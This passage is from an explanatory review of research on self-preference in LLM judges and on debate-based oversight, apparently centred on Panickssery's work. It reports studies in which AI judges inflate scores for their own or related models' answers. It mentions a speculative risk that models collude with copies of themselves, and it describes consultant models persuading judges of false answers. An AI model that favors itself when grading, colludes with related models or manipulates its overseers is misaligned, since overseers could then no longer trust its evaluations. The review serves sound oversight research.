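where each vote is the probability the judge gives to that answer against the same, better rival. They applied it to data or setups from four earlier studies, with 16 judges and 37,448 comparisons.

Most of the apparent bias disappeared. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave its own wrong answers to math problems an average vote of 33% and other models' wrong answers 38%. Across the experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' general difficulty with such questions, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

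The reductions behind that average vary widely. When a judge preferred the replacement to its own answer, the reduction was more than 100%, which offsets cases where bias remained. The average reduction on the mathematics problems was almost 99%, yet Qwen2.5-72B still favored its own wrong answers over other models' by 20 percentage points. That result is based on only 20 wrong answers.

The control also weakens some of the evidence about recognition. In the reading task that Mahbub and Feng used for their synonym test, two of the three judges favored other models' wrong answers over their own by about seven points. Only Llama 4 Scout continued to favor its own, by 6.5 points. Changing two words may still have reduced the votes for a judge's own wrong answers, but for the other two judges those votes were not evidence of favoritism.

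In the rerun of the 2024 summarization test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the replacements to their own losing summaries. This result calls for a more cautious reading. GPT-4's replacements came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose summaries may have lost to the same rival by a smaller margin than GPT-4's own. The test gives no support for unjustified self-preference in GPT-4, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

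### Comparing the judge with other judges

Summaries and open-ended answers have no answer key, so researchers compare the judge with people or with other models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a neutral judge's preference from the model's own. If a model prefers its own answers at 0.70 and the neutral judge prefers them at 0.60, the score is 0.10. This method is simple, but errors can cancel out, so a judge that wrongly picks its own text as often as it wrongly rejects it scores zero.

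Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used a regression instead. They collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts, had three people rate each answer on up to six qualities, and had the same nine models rate them too. In simplified form, their equation is

judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model from the same family wrote it. The coefficient γ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers over equally good ones. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and leniency is zero, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 from the judge that wrote it, while an equally good answer from an unrelated model gets 0.40.

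The bonus was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models and negative for Llama 3 8B. It was small, around 0.02 when most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size. For most models, the bonus was smaller on summaries than on open questions, so the bias may be comparatively weak on the task used in the 2024 paper.

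The most recent evidence points to a larger effect. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The researchers measured

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

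All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. In simulated patient consultations, the average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Every judge ranks the same answer, so the answer's quality doesn't count toward the measured bias. A win rate would have missed the bias in Qwen3.8-27B, which ranked its own answer above only 19% of competing answers but still placed it slightly higher than the other judges did. Raw scores would have been misleading for GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a five-point scale but ranked them above 94% of competing answers.

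The figure of 1.22 places is probably slightly too high, because the other judges also move their own answers up, which pushes the rest down. If all eight do this equally, the figure is too high by about a seventh. A more serious limitation is that the seven other models are not medical authorities. A model might rank its own answers higher because it accounts for something the others miss, and the physicians' review that could settle this is incomplete. The result shows that models rank their own answers higher than other models rank the same answers, which is strong evidence of self-preference but weaker evidence that the preference is unjustified.

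Chae and colleagues found almost no self-preference when models judged unlabeled story selections, which involved no model's own prose. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than others' on the seven-point scale, but nearly all the other judges rated them highly too. After the researchers controlled for quality and strictness, the average bonus judges gave their own selections was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers left out two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores.

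The contrast with the medical study suggests that self-preference without author labels depends largely on how a text is written, and less on explicit knowledge of the author. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each medical answer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

### Do stronger models show less of it?

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer opportunities to favor a worse answer of their own. On the occasions when they are wrong, though, they seem to favor themselves more. Chen and colleagues found that the harmful rate rose with ability, clearly in mathematics and factual questions and more weakly in programming. The pattern largely survived when Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the votes for other models' mistakes, as their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, show:

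| Judge | Vote for own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8% | 7.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

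Part of this trend could come from imperfect control for quality. A strong model's wrong answer may be better argued than a weak model's wrong answer, so even a fair judge could find it more convincing. That would produce a positive excess for strong models and a negative one for weak models. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they took replacements only from models of similar accuracy, though with more uncertainty. The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues has the same weakness. If the human ratings miss some of a strong model's advantage, the missed part looks like a bonus the model gives its own text. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept a positive bonus when the researchers replaced the human ratings with ratings by other models.

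The medical study avoids this problem by keeping the answer fixed, and it found no clear relation between quality and bias. The two GPT models had the largest bias, though their answers ranked only second and fourth. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers and had a bias of 0.97 places. That bias could hardly have been larger, because the other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average and Opus put them first almost every time.

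## What follows for AI-assisted evaluation and oversight

Panickssery and colleagues conclude from their results that a model grading a benchmark could score other models too high simply because they resemble it. They add that in reward modeling and constitutional AI, a grader that resembles the model in training could be too generous and so supervise it less well. If a model learns from its own feedback, each round of training could strengthen the bias. More speculatively, they warn that a model that recognizes a copy of itself in another role could exploit that copy or collude with it.

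These conclusions go beyond what the experiments measured. The researchers tested whether a model favors its own summaries, but not whether it favors summaries by similar models, and they did not train any model on an evaluator's scores.

The argument about reward modeling also assumes that the bias raises some answers' scores more than others. Training usually reinforces answers that score higher than the model's other answers. If three answers deserve 3, 4 and 5 points and the reward model adds one point to each for a familiar style, the ranking stays the same and the bias does no harm. If some answers get a larger bonus than others, training would push the model toward whatever earns the larger bonus. Training a model on its own feedback could amplify the bias in the same way.

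### Do judges favor models like themselves?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how often they make the same mistakes:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

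Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in 14 subjects, and each model's true accuracy was measured on multiple-choice versions of them. Qwen2.5-72B judged the small Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B only 67%, although their true accuracies were 41% and 51%. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.60 and 0.65 for the five smaller judges and between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four larger ones.

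This does not require recognition, since a judge may accept mistakes it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues also point out that they found a correlation and did not vary the models' similarity to test its effect.

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues offers another check, because it included two models from each of four developers. On average, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers caution that this average includes models judging their own answers, so it cannot separate a preference for oneself from a preference for a sibling model. They also report an average bias of 1.22 places for models judging their own answers, which allows a rough separation. If siblings were neutral, the family figure would be only about 0.6. Together, the two averages imply that, compared with judges from other families, a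 sibling ranked an answer about 1.2 places higher and the model that wrote it about 1.4 places higher. Most of the apparent self-preference in that study therefore extends to the sibling model.

Models can also come to resemble a judge through training, since developers often train small models on text from larger ones. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another. Their score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average under its own and its opponent's teachers. A student that wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other averages 50%, so its score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

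With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the scores were 24% and 28% for the two small models. With Llama and Gemini they were 16% and 22%, but with GPT-4o and Llama they were close to zero. But the judges couldn't recognize their students' text. GPT-4o picked out its own student's answer in 52% of pairs, Gemini in 44% and Llama in 30%. A small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, so the teachers had left traces in the text. The 2024 hypothesis does not explain this favoritism, because the judges favored the text without recognizing where it came from.

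### Learning from a similar model's feedback

In another test, closer to reward modeling, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini only choose the better of two answers to each prompt, then trained the students on those choices. The score fell from 24% to 5%. A judge's preferences can therefore influence a student through feedback, though much less than through text the student imitates. The test shows that the judge later overrates the student, but it doesn't show that the student has become worse.

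There is also evidence that a model learns less from a similar supervisor, which has little to correct if the two already agree. This effect is separate from favoritism. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the two had made different mistakes beforehand, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy.

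In the same study, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even when the models came from different developers. The comparison covered 130 models available by early 2025, so it doesn't establish that the trend has continued. If it has, it will be harder to find an independent supervisor for the strongest models than for weak ones.

Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-preference grew during self-refinement. In their own experiment, labeling text as the model's own was enough to raise the ratings it received. This may partly explain the growth, since a self-refinement prompt may label the draft the same way. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a similar effect when a prompt does no more than place an action in the model's own turn of a conversation.

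### Hiding authorship

To counter self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues propose disguising texts so that the evaluator cannot recognize its own. They recommend making this standard practice if later tests show that self-preference is as pervasive as ordering bias.

Later tests differ on how common self-preference is. All eight judges in the medical study favored their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models, then paired answers with nearly equal scores. Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the strongest against its own.

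Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline meant to remove the effect of a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. But the baseline counts every pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its preferences. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them would still appear to favor itself. The results therefore show which judges favor their own answers over others of similar quality, but not why.

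Mahbub and Feng's synonym experiment is the most direct test of hiding authorship. The benefit extended to four more judges but was modest. When their own answers were wrong, Mistral Small chose the correct rival answer 33.5% of the time after the synonym edits, up from 26.8%, and Kimi K2 did so 32.2% of the time, up from 28.8%. The edits also affected cases where the judge had correctly preferred its own answer. Across both kinds of cases, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges with the strongest harmful self-preference.

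Mahbub and Feng then rewrote computer programs in a different style without changing what the programs did. This made judges better at rejecting their own faulty programs, but not always because they recognized them less often. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its programs with GPT-3.5's, its judgments went from 23% to 55% correct, while its rate of recognizing its own program stayed at about 14%. Against Llama 3.2 1B, its judgments went from 67% to 83% correct, though it recognized none of its own programs before or after the rewriting. These comparisons involve few programs, but they suggest that removing a favored style can help even when recognition stays the same.

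Rewriting answers to change their style has not worked reliably either. It backfired when the judge paraphrased its rival's answer, and Li and colleagues found no benefit from paraphrasing on pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 wrongly favored models trained on its output more often than it wrongly rejected them, by 17.8 percentage points before paraphrasing and 18.7 after. Estimating the bias on separate examples and correcting the scores for it lowered the difference to 7.3 points. But those examples need human verdicts, which are scarce in the cases where developers most want to rely on a model.

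Another option is to change how the judge reaches its verdict. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average among the strongly biased judges. They describe their baseline as scoring answers one at a time, so some of the gain may come from comparing answers side by side. Written criteria alone seem to do little to reduce bias. In the medical study, the average bias was 1.22 places with a scoring guide and 1.26 without one.

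Mahbub and Feng recommend that developers not let a model judge its own work and that they take a majority vote among several judges. Ansari and colleagues add that the judges should come from different model families. Both recommendations are sensible, and the sibling result makes the second important. But a panel corrects errors only if its members make different ones, and hiding authorship cannot remove a mistake that all the judges share.

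### Panickssery's debate experiments

A judge may also be too weak to tell whether an answer is right, whoever wrote it. One proposed solution is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers. Each is meant to expose the other's errors so that the judge can more easily tell which answer is right.

In August 2024 Panickssery reported a test of debate on 100 grade-school math problems, each with a correct solution and a model-written wrong one. He used four models as judges and seven as debaters, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He compared debate with a judge working alone and with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge for a randomly assigned answer.

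Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge working alone. Judges also did not become more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, as he measured by Elo ratings, a chess scoring system based on wins and losses. Some earlier studies had found both benefits on reading tasks, where the debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge. In the math problems, the judge has all the information and may lack only the skill to use it. Debate may therefore be better at passing on facts than at making up for weak reasoning.

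Panickssery also saw some evidence of self-preference in how the judges ranked the debaters:

| Debater | Rank from Llama 2 7B | Rank from Llama 3 8B | Rank from GPT-3.5 | Rank from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

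Only GPT-3.5 ranked itself first, and GPT-4o also ranked GPT-3.5 first. On the medical study's measure of rank bias, which compares a model's ranking of itself with the other judges' rankings of it, Llama 2 7B ranked itself 3.7 places higher than the others did, GPT-4o 1.7 places higher and GPT-3.5 1.3 places higher, while Llama 3 8B ranked itself one place lower. Judges from a debater's own model family also ranked it higher on average in four of five cases, with Llama 3 8B again the exception.

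This fits the claim that judges favor similar models, but four judges are too few to establish it. The ratings may reflect more than argument quality, since no judge placed GPT-4o higher than fifth.

### A benchmark for oversight methods

The project grew into the 2025 benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues. Panickssery started and advised it and ran exploratory experiments. Pallavi Sudhir developed the framework, and Kaunismaa ran the main experiments.

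They argue that a judge's accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. Suppose a model chooses which answer to defend and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time in their trial, so the judge would be highly accurate without overseeing anything. They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

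Here p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the judge's probability for the false answer after a model has argued for that one. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. A positive difference means that a model does better by arguing for the true answer than for the false one.

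For their results, the researchers replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which use squared errors and cannot become infinite. Their formula then simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), so the same example gives 0.4 and the maximum is 2.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
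| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate ranked first, but only slightly ahead of the judge alone. A score of 1.24 means the judge working alone gave the right answer an average probability of 81%. When both sides argued at the same time, debate raised this to about 85%, assuming equally matched debaters. The experiment used 100 questions and a single judge model, GPT-4o mini.

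Consultancy did much worse, and the judge believed false answers almost as readily as true ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that asking questions left the judge open to manipulation, which is plausible because a single argument without questions did far less damage. However, the consultants' instructions were also different and told them that their sole goal was to convince the judge.

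The result for debate looks more favorable than in 2024, although both experiments used problems from the same collection. The new measure is unlikely to be the main reason, since for simultaneous debate and for a judge working alone it amounts to scoring the judge's answers. The models and the format also changed. The 2024 results varied among four judges, some very weak, and each debate lasted one turn. The benchmark used one fairly capable judge, newer debaters (some with calculators) and debates of two or four turns. Debate may help that judge without helping judges in general.

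The researchers also found that honesty gave more capable debaters a larger scoring advantage, again unlike in 2024. They measured capability by the score a debater could expect if it tended to choose the side that scored better. In a simultaneous debate between two copies of one model, this expected score and the agent score difference both depend only on the probability the judge assigns to the true answer, so they necessarily rise together when the judge favors that answer. The trend is therefore weak evidence that debate will keep working as models improve.

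Panickssery's other public writing, on Substack and LessWrong, is mostly about writing, history, admissions and politics.
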